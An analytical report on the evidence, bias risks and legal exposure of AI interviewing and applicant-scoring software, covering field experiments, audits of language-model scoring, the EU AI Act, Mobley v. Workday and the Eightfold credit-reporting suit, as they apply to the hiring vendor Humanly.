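The largest of the experiments took place in the Philippines between March and June 2025. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions paying about $280 to $435 a month. PSG received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 eligible.

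The experiment randomly assigned eligible applications to three groups. Human recruiters were to interview 13,557 applicants, an AI voice agent was to interview 40,103, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of their language and analytical skills.

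Whether an AI or a person asked the questions, human recruiters reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer the applicant a job. The table shows the results as shares of all applications in each group.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

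For every 1,000 applications, the AI group had about ten more offers, ten more people who started work and eight more who were still there a month later. In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. When PSG surveyed its recruiters, only 15% predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers.

Of the people who started work, 82% in both groups were still employed after a month (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). The AI group had more people in work at that point because more of them had started, not because new employees stayed longer.

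Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. In the transcripts, it covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. The recruiters more often ended an interview early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that the AI's interviews were more consistent but still responded to each applicant. They also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

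Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted and rated those slightly higher, at 2.01 on a three-point scale compared with 1.90. Yet the applicants in the AI group did no better on the analytical test and slightly worse on the language test. The finding on productivity is important because leniency alone would probably have produced weaker employees. A stricter experiment would have had a second recruiter judge all the interviews from transcripts that did not reveal the interviewer.

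The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults disrupted another 7%. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

PSG supplied the data and has an interest in the result. Jabarian and Henkel write that the firm had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became PSG's chief AI economist, an unpaid advisory position, and renewed a research partnership with the firm for five years. Jabarian and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis that favored the firm.

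The experiment provides little evidence for Kumar's claim about ignored applicants. PSG tries to interview as many people as possible, so applicants in the human group could expect to talk to a recruiter. The experiment therefore compared AI interviews with human interviews rather than with no response.

PSG's results may also not carry over to a restaurant chain. The firm had a steady supply of openings and made an offer to anyone who cleared its quality bar, so a better interview could lead to more offers, whereas a restaurant branch that needs one cook can hire only one. A phone interview in English is also much closer to a customer service agent's work than to a cook's.

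### Why the experiment does not validate automatic scores

The AI tested in the Philippines asked the questions, and people did the judging. Humanly's software also scores the answers, which it could do badly even if it interviews well, and an employer can let it move applicants forward automatically.

Suppose good questions from the AI lead an applicant for the cook's job to say that she has never run a grill alone but has worked beside one for two years. A branch manager reading the transcript might decide that she could learn the rest in a week, while scoring software might record that she lacks grill experience and rank her 40th out of 60. The Philippine experiment can support using AI to ask the questions, but it provides no evidence about using software to rank applicants.

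PSG's recruiters also had language test results. They gave these more weight, and their interview ratings less, when the AI had conducted the interview than when they had conducted it themselves. An employer that relies only on an AI interview score would not have that second source. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent conversation can still reward a communication style unrelated to the job.

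To validate the scores, an employer would have to compare them with how people later perform. The simplest way would be to score every applicant, hide the scores from the people who hire, and check them against the new hires' performance after six months. The employer still wouldn't know how the applicants it turned down would have performed.

### Experiments that included AI scores

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided that problem by following applicants wherever they went to work. In 2024 the researchers advertised programming, web design and content jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited many of the applicants to a one-way interview, in which applicants recorded answers without an interviewer. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters each scored 1,019 interviews. The researchers then checked on LinkedIn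 what jobs the applicants had 12 months later.

The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether people had found jobs and how senior those jobs were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. Recruiters also tended to let the first answer influence how they scored the rest, while the AI judged each answer more independently. The share of women would have been over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI's scores than on one based on the recruiters', and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities would have been over 7 points higher.

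This is the best evidence here in favour of automatic scores, though having a job a year later doesn't show that someone is good at it. The result may also be partly circular, because more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the recruitment platform that took part in the study. If some applicants later went through the same scoring tool at other companies, high scores would have helped them get the jobs that the scores then appeared to predict.

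*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested AI scores as an aid to recruiters. Both took place at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. Two of the four researchers have ties to micro1, which has a commercial interest in the findings.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs had completed the AI interview. One group of recruiters saw each applicant's CV and a score based on it, while another group also saw the AI's report. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone the recruiters had shortlisted, without knowing which group had chosen each candidate. They passed 46% of the candidates chosen by recruiters who had seen the report and 29% of the others. The difference was 17.5 percentage points before rounding, but the true difference could be much smaller or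 larger, as the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 1 to 34 points.

The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applications for a junior software job to either the usual process or one that began with an AI interview. Candidates shortlisted after an AI interview passed the final interview 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted through the usual process. The interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so chance alone could explain the difference, although it is in the same direction as the first experiment's result.

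These experiments offer some support for Kumar's claim about overlooked applicants. In the first, recruiters who saw the AI's report chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger interview ratings, some of whom might not have passed an ordinary CV check. The report was also most useful for junior candidates. Aka and colleagues tested this on older data by measuring the chance of ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the AI's ratings raised that chance from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest.

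But about 75% of the invited applicants never completed the interview. At that rate, about 46 of the restaurant chain's 186 applicants would finish. By Kumar's account, a recruiter would have called only nine of the 186 under the old process, so most of the 140 or so who didn't finish would have been ignored anyway, but a few might have been among the nine. Aka and colleagues conclude that AI interviews shift part of the burden of screening from companies to applicants.

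People who dropped out may have been less serious about finding work. Five months later, 16% of them listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the AI interview and failed it. This small gap doesn't show that the dropouts would have been worse at the job. Avery and colleagues found that one-way interviews deterred some of the most qualified applicants.

Both sets of experiments covered technology jobs, not restaurant or warehouse work. An interviewer for a technology job can ask about specific skills, and in the second experiment, the AI rated 21% of the people who completed micro1's interview as "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed. An interview for a cook's job may have fewer such claims to check, and a trial shift would check them better.

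### How pooled results hid racial gaps at pymetrics

An automatic score can predict success and still disadvantage a group of applicants. The largest study of this problem used data from pymetrics, a company whose software assessed people through online games. The study is relevant to Humanly mainly for its method, because pymetrics did not sell conversational interviews.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played up to 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job, then recommended applicants who played similarly. Employers usually rejected the rest.

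Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined all the applications and found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the combined data, in which the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When they then looked at each position separately, they found many that failed the rule.

In an invented example of how both results can be true, a restaurant chain uses the same vendor to screen applicants for cook and cashier jobs.

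| | White applicants who passed | Black applicants who passed | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 120 of 200 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Cashiers | 120 of 200 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 1.10 |
| Both jobs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 108 of 200 (54%) | 0.90 |

The combined ratio of 0.90 is well above the rule's threshold of 0.80, but it averages a disadvantage in one job with an advantage in the other. A Black applicant who wants to be a cook gains nothing from the higher pass rate for cashiers. A vendor that combines results from many employers can hide much more, because it averages more jobs.

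In the real data, about 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) had a substantial and statistically significant gap that disadvantaged Black applicants. The rest of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants who reported their race, so nobody knows how many of them had similar gaps.

The 10.6% figure corrects for gaps that look significant by chance when researchers test hundreds of positions. Without that correction, it would be 17.6%. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to the 82 or so positions with a gap, and the software would have recommended another 11,513 of those applications if it had passed them at the rate of the most successful group. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had such a gap.

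Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and the games contained no names or photographs. So gaps can appear even when a vendor removes obvious signs of race, as Humanly says it does. These gaps don't prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they couldn't tell whether the models chose good employees.

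Of the people who applied for four jobs, pymetrics' software rejected 10% all four times. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect almost a year of applications.

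Some of the repeated rejections may have been deserved, since a weak applicant would do badly with independent employers too. Bommasani and colleagues found no pattern of repeated rejection in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US companies, but that experiment used fictional CVs written to be about equally attractive, while real applicants vary in strength.

In a simulation with 939 of the applicants, each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models tested, but some would have had to apply widely to find jobs they suited. Humanly plans to interview people once and supply them to many employers. If all those employers relied on one score from that interview, a mistake in the score would affect the applicant's chances with every employer. Humanly could reduce this risk by letting people repeat the interview and scoring it again for each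 job.

### Audits of language models that score applicants

Humanly's scoring relies on language models, which researchers have also tested directly. The study closest to Humanly's use of them is *Invisible Filters* (2025), an audit of scores for interview transcripts. The researchers replaced names and places with neutral labels in 99 simulated first-round interviews from India and 95 from the United Kingdom. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, rate each transcript on four job-related measures.

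GPT-4o scored the Indian transcripts lower on all four. The researchers see this as a possible bias towards Western ways of speaking. The gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the two groups gave different answers and some of the difference could be real. But it is a warning for employers whose applicants learned English in different countries. Newer models would need the same test.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of CVs whose names suggested different races, using 24,024 paired job postings for each model. Only one model favoured names associated with White people. Models that favoured names associated with Black people also tended to favour women's names. Similarly, Avery and colleagues' AI tool scored women and underrepresented minorities higher than the recruiters did.

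A preference for either group is a problem if the applicants are otherwise the same. The results also differed between models, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about another. If Humanly changed the language model behind its scores, its customers would have reason to ask for a new test, even if the questions and criteria stayed the same.

Evidence on disability gives some reason to doubt Kumar's claim about neurodivergent applicants. *ABLEIST* (2025) examined hiring conversations that language models wrote about fictional candidates. Adding a disability to a candidate's profile made various kinds of prejudiced content between 1.15 and 58 times as common. For autistic candidates, the models were especially likely to produce what the study calls "superhumanization", roughly, treating a disability as a source of extraordinary powers.

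That study measured how models write about people with a disclosed disability. An applicant who doesn't mention autism in an interview might face a different problem, such as a low score for short or very literal answers. An AI interviewer may also help some people by removing the need for eye contact or small talk. A test would need to measure the interview and the score separately, because Kumar could be right about the interview but not the score.

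Vendors' own audits also require careful reading. According to BABL AI's *Eightfold AI Interviewer Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), the auditor examined Eightfold's own bias tests and checked whether the company had described them accurately, rather than testing the product independently.

### What applicants and employers tell surveyors

Most surveys find that applicants want a person involved. In the 2026 Morgan McKinley survey reported by Stan, only 5% of candidates were willing to let AI decide without a person. A further 44% would agree to an AI decision if a person took part in it, and about half chose neither. Morgan McKinley is a recruitment firm that earns its money from the work of human recruiters, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

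Staffmark, a staffing company with a similar interest, asked more than 3,000 workers about each stage of hiring. *'Not a chatbot'* (Tilo, 2026) reported that 70% wanted people to lead the stage between applying and the interview, while 30% preferred technology. Opinion on the job search was much more evenly split, at 53% to 47%. Humanly's chatbot works in the stage where respondents most wanted a person.

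These answers don't contradict Kumar's claim about ignored applicants. Staffmark asked people to choose between a person and technology, and almost anyone might prefer a person who is available. It would be fairer to test his claim by asking people whether they would prefer an AI interview today or a 5% chance of a human one next week.

Surveys of employers come from companies with commercial interests. According to Tilo, BambooHR, which sells HR software and benefits when trust in AI interviews seems normal, reported that 67% of HR professionals would trust AI to interview someone without a person present. BambooHR also published Kumar's argument about ignored applicants. *No candidate left behind amid record applicant volume thanks to conversational AI* says that candidates ask an AI three questions on average and a human two, which Kumar takes as a sign that they feel more comfortable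 with the AI. In the Philippine experiment, however, applicants tended to ask the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters.

Estimates of how many employers use AI to hire vary widely. HireRight, which sells background checks, reported that 17% of North American employers used AI for recruitment. The Morgan McKinley survey implies a share of up to 64% across seven markets. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The surveys covered different countries and years, and a simple keyword filter may count as an algorithm in one but not as AI in another.

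Applicants may not know whether an AI has evaluated them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment with about 1,900 people from an online research panel, 74.9% said that an AI had evaluated them before and 12.6% weren't sure. People who join such panels are probably more familiar with technology than the average applicant for a kitchen job.

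### What applicants choose

When applicants in the Philippine experiment could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office. Convenience probably explains much of this preference, because the AI could interview people as soon as they received the invitation.

The way PSG offered the choice may have raised the figure. If an applicant didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer the applicant preferred. Some applicants may have chosen the AI because they were already on the phone with it. Applicants also knew that a person would make the decision, so the figure can't be compared with the 5% in the Morgan McKinley survey who would accept a decision by AI alone.

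Applicants in the AI and human groups were about equally likely to recommend the firm, with average ratings of 8.97 and 8.84 out of 10. Applicants found the AI less natural. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group, but only 84 people across both groups reported any. Just 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and people who had given up on the firm were presumably less likely to.

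Avery and colleagues found that, compared with no interview, a one-way interview cut the share of American applicants who continued with their application by about 53%, while a live online interview with a person cut it by 20%. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the one-way interview. In a separate experiment, people thought one-way interviews were less fair and expected more competition, because a company can invite almost everyone to one.

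The Philippine applicants may have been more willing because their interview was a two-way conversation of 10 to 20 minutes and they had good reason to expect a quick decision. The American applicants had to record answers for a machine and may have had other options. Humanly's voice and video interviews are more like the Philippine ones, but most of its customers' applicants are in the United States, as Avery's were. A restaurant chain could measure its own dropout rate by inviting a random half of its applicants to an AI interview and the other half to a phone call with a recruiter.

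Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer carries some risk for them. In the Philippines, those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person, averaging 3.14 out of 6 on the language test compared with 3.37. An employer that noticed this could treat choosing the AI as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built on the same experiment, in which employers that use this information hire more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. An employer could avoid this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

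## Laws that apply to the combined product

US law will probably affect Humanly sooner than the EU AI Act, which Stan's report on the purchase stressed, because the customers that Humanly and CareerArc name are mostly North American. Microsoft, Domino's and MGM Resorts are US companies, as are the restaurant chains that used Sprockets. CareerArc's testimonials come from employers in the United States and Canada.

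The EU Act can still apply to a company in Bellevue. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that the Act may cover a US company whose recruitment tool assesses candidates based in the EU. The Act does not apply to a restaurant chain that hires only in Ohio, but it might apply to Microsoft if the company used Humanly to interview applicants in Dublin. Humanly does not appear to publish how many of its interviews involve people in the EU.

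### How the EU AI Act would classify each product

The Act sets its heavier duties for high-risk AI systems, and its Annex III lists the categories. One category is AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Humanly already sold products for the last two uses, and CareerArc's business is close to the first.

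A system in this category can avoid the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it has no material influence on the decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. A supplier that relies on it must document its reasons and register the system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

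The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions for consultation in May 2026. Its web page of worked examples, *Employment*, covers several products much like Humanly's. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. The classifications below are inferences from these examples.

| Product or function | Probable classification | Closest example or reason |
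|---|---|---|
| HireSocial posts about company culture | Not high-risk | Employer-brand advertising |
| HireSocial posts about openings | Uncertain, probably not high-risk | Targeted job advertising, but HireSocial doesn't select viewers |
| Job Maps | Outside the Act | No apparent use of AI |
| Chat that schedules interviews or sends reminders | Exempt | Interview scheduling |
| Chat that screens applicants | High-risk | Filtering of applications |
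| Scoring and ranking | High-risk | Scoring of applicants' answers |
| AI interviewer with scores | High-risk | Scoring of applicants' answers |
| AI interviewer without scores | Uncertain | No close example |

HireSocial is the hardest to classify. In the Commission's example of targeted advertising, the software analyses people's browsing and characteristics and then picks an audience. HireSocial leaves the choice of audience to the social network. But the Commission treats targeted advertising as high-risk because it can affect who learns about a vacancy, and so can the choice of which profiles to publish on. If Humanly used screening scores to decide where to publish, it would be much harder to argue that HireSocial does no targeting. If the chain pays to promote a post, the network's advertising system does the targeting and would probably itself be high-risk.

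Job Maps probably falls outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output, and putting a pin at a branch's address doesn't require inference. A later version that recommended jobs to each visitor might meet the definition.

Whether the chat counts as AI that filters applications depends largely on how the software treats an answer. A fixed rule that rejects anyone who ticks "no" to weekend shifts may not be AI. If a language model determines whether an answer like "every shift except Sunday mornings" is good enough, it is filtering applications.

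An AI interviewer that only asks questions and passes on a transcript, as in the Philippine experiment, might qualify as preparation for a human assessment. But the AI's follow-up questions affect what the recruiter reads. An employer can't resolve the classification just by having a person sign off on the result. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that, in the Commission's view, human involvement alone does not change the classification.

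The Commission also counts software that searches online profiles and CV databases for candidates as high-risk, which would probably cover Teamable. Tools that help candidates improve their CVs are not high-risk if only the candidate sees the results. Humanly's practice interviews could be excluded for a similar reason, but a "skip-the-line" product that sent practice results to employers would not be.

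### Duties, dates and the ban on inferring emotions

The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the supplier and the employer. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists these duties as risk assessment, technical documentation, bias testing, human oversight, disclosure and continuous monitoring. As the supplier, Humanly would have to do most of the technical work. It would assess the risks, check its training data for bias, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee and override it.

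The employer would have to follow Humanly's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is being used. A branch manager who opens only the ten highest-scoring interviews out of 60 would be overseeing the system poorly. Rejected applicants could also ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved the date for hiring software to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) advises employers to treat the delay as extra preparation time, not a reprieve. This is sensible advice for buyers, because a two-year contract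 signed today would still be running when the duties begin.

The transparency duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. People in the EU who deal directly with an AI system must be told so unless it is obvious, whether or not the system is high-risk. Stan points out that this covers chat of the kind Humanly sells. It also covers the AI interviewer. An interviewer modelled on a real employee, like the one in Humanly's 2025 demonstration, may also need to be labelled as a deepfake.

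Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices extend this to recruitment. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It would apply to software that concluded from an applicant's voice that she was nervous, but not to software that judged only the words in a transcript.

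This makes Humanly's conflicting accounts of whether it scores tone and sentiment more serious. If Humanly scores sentiment from applicants' words alone, the ban probably does not apply. If it uses the sound of their voices, it would have to switch that function off for applicants in the EU. An employer there could ask Humanly for a written answer before using the product.

### Mobley v. Workday

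The most important US case on hiring software is against Workday, which has since bought Humanly's rival Paradox. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him.

Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. For the age claim, the plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). One practice at issue is the use of Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Mobley also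 alleges that Workday's software connected to pymetrics, the company whose game-based assessments had racial gaps in many individual jobs. Workday told the court that its connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

Workday's first defence was that it is a software company and employed none of the people involved. But federal discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. If the restaurant chain paid a recruitment firm to reject applicants on its behalf, the firm would be the chain's agent for that task and could be liable if it discriminated. Mobley argues that employers delegated the same task to Workday's software.

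In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to go ahead. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Lin reasoned that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. She dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated intentionally and that it acted as an employment agency (Midpage, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024).

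At that stage a judge asks only whether the claim would be valid if the alleged facts were true. The case has since grown, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

- In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim together. More than 15,000 people have done so.
- In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported.
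- On 22 June 2026 she held that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday because the plaintiffs say it designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. This can help applicants who live elsewhere.
- In early July she refused to let Workday appeal against the March decision before the case ends, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

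The July decision is the latest significant ruling. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings, which Lin will hear on 9 March 2027.

Workday's strongest new argument concerns causation. It says the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the rejections alone don't show that the software was responsible. Workday also says that the data it handed over include no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation.

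Applicants are unlikely to know which employers used a score, so the evidence has to come mostly from Workday. In late May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold bias-testing data that its lawyers had prepared (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

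### What the case could mean for Humanly

Some functions of Humanly's software resemble the software in Mobley's complaint more than others. If the restaurant chain sets it to reject anyone who cannot legally work in the country, the software only applies the chain's rule. But if a language model gives the cook 3 out of 5 for problem solving and ranks her 40th, Humanly has contributed its own judgement. The chain could be liable in either case, but Humanly's risk is greater in the second.

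Having a human reviewer may not remove that risk. Workday argued that its software cannot reject applicants without some employer involvement. Lin answered in 2025 that Mobley's theory covers taking part in the decision, not just automatic rejection.

CareerArc's location could also matter. In the June ruling, Lin treated Workday as answerable for its own conduct in California, whether or not its customers were liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Humanly is based in Washington State, but CareerArc was based in Burbank, California. If staff in Burbank helped to develop software that used screening scores, an applicant in Ohio might try to sue under California law. Such a claim would extend the ruling, which concerned a company that allegedly ran the whole screening process from California.

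Humanly's plan to supply candidates could expose it to liability as an employment agency. Lin dismissed that claim against Workday because Workday did not procure employees for its customers. A company that delivers interviewed cooks to a restaurant chain and charges per hire comes much closer to doing so. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that an employment agency is liable if it refuses to refer people on prohibited grounds. If Humanly counted as one, it could be responsible for whom it leaves off its list as well as for how it scores the chain's applicants.

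### The Eightfold suit and Humanly's candidate database

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued Humanly's rival Eightfold in January 2026 without alleging bias. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for regulating credit bureaus and background checks.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer report broadly, to include information about someone's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency provides for use in deciding whether to employ them. A reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others in return for payment. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold draws on profiles of more than a billion people and scores applicants from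 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success.

If the scores are consumer reports, Eightfold must make certain disclosures, obtain assurances from employers about how they use the reports, and let applicants see and correct them. The plaintiffs say it did none of this. According to the National Law Review, the law sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation.

Eightfold denies being a reporting agency. It says it sells software that employers use internally and that its data come from candidates and customers. In April 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

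The source of the data may decide the case. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the law, advised that a supplier of hiring scores could be covered if it used data from other employers or public sources. *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the bureau later withdrew this guidance. The withdrawal did not change the wording of the law, so a court could still reach the same conclusion.

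On that reasoning, Humanly's ordinary screening is relatively safe. When the restaurant chain's applicants answer the chain's questions and only the chain receives the score, Humanly looks like a software supplier. Its database of 600 million profiles looks more like Eightfold's, because Humanly gathers the profiles from online sources, ATS partners and other employers. If Humanly used those profiles to assess a cook and sold the result to the chain, Kistler's argument would apply almost unchanged.

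It is harder to tell whether stored interviews count as consumer reports. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* discusses a possible exemption for information from a company's own dealings with the applicant. A transcript of Humanly's own interview might qualify, but a score that also drew on the cook's online profile might not. Humanly could therefore have a reason to keep the interviews separate from the profiles, although combining them might make the database more useful to employers.

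The possible damages are large for a company of Humanly's size. If every interview produced an unlawful report and the violations were wilful, damages for 9,000 interviews a day, at the minimum of $100 each, would equal Humanly's entire $52 million of funding in about two months. This worst case assumes that several disputed points all go against Humanly. The company could reduce the risk cheaply by showing candidates their reports and correcting mistakes before employers see them.

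### City and state rules

Mobley and Kistler both rely on laws older than the software. New York City and several states have written newer rules specifically for AI in hiring.

| Place | Main requirement | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent bias audit every year, public results, notice to applicants | Employers and employment agencies | In force |
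| Illinois | No discriminatory use of AI, notice to applicants | Employers | In force since January 2026 |
| California, civil rights rules | Discrimination law applies to automated decision systems | Employers and their agents | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Notice and, in some cases, a right to opt out | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Effective 1 January 2027 |
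| Colorado | Notice and disclosure about automated tools | Companies that use them in decisions such as hiring | Effective 1 January 2027 |

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only law here that requires an outside audit. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. Under some conditions, an employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, which could hide gaps in individual jobs, as the combined data from pymetrics did.

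*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties in New York reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement. A restaurant chain with a branch in Manhattan would still need an audit if Humanly's scores substantially helped it choose cooks. The chain would be responsible for the audit, but Humanly has most of the information an auditor would need.

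Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, but has not settled what the notice must contain. The state proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and withdrew them in June. Epstein Becker Green suggests that employers use the withdrawn rules as a guide, which would mean disclosing the product's name, its purpose and the data it collects. An older Illinois law requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent beforehand.

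California's civil rights rules encourage employers to test their software for bias. When the state investigates a complaint, it may consider whether the employer did so and count a lack of testing against it. A 2026 Connecticut law has a similar provision and also bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will also have to tell applicants the software's trade name, so applicants would learn that they were dealing with Humanly.

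Colorado passed the most far-reaching law in 2024. It would have required employers to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI and to assess the risks every year. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A court paused enforcement, and in May the state replaced the law with a narrower one. The state published draft rules in August, and xAI's suit is still pending, so the details could change again.

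### Federal attempts to limit state rules

No federal law overrides these rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "excessive state regulation" of AI, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws. The task force had not brought a case of its own by about September 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so employers still have to comply.

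Congress might not remove the hiring rules either. A bipartisan draft bill published in June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development, but it would let them regulate how employers use AI. The sponsors had not formally introduced it when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it.

The federal retreat from disparate impact may matter more. In April 2025 Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. A year earlier, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley. Applicants can still bring such claims, but they have to find lawyers and pay for experts, which is difficult for someone who applied for one kitchen job. Texas's AI law is already closer to the administration's view, since it covers only intentional discrimination.

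### The dispute over who should answer for the software

Suppliers object that the rules hold them responsible for other people's decisions. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each chooses its own settings, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. The objection is fair as a point about causation, since Humanly cannot control whether a chain uses its score to reject everyone below 4 or ignores it.

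This argument is weaker as a reason to exempt suppliers altogether. The chain cannot inspect the model that produced the score, and a branch manager could not correct it anyway. The supplier chose the model and can compare results across many employers. If only the employer were liable, the supplier would have the least reason to look for faults, even though it is best able to find them.

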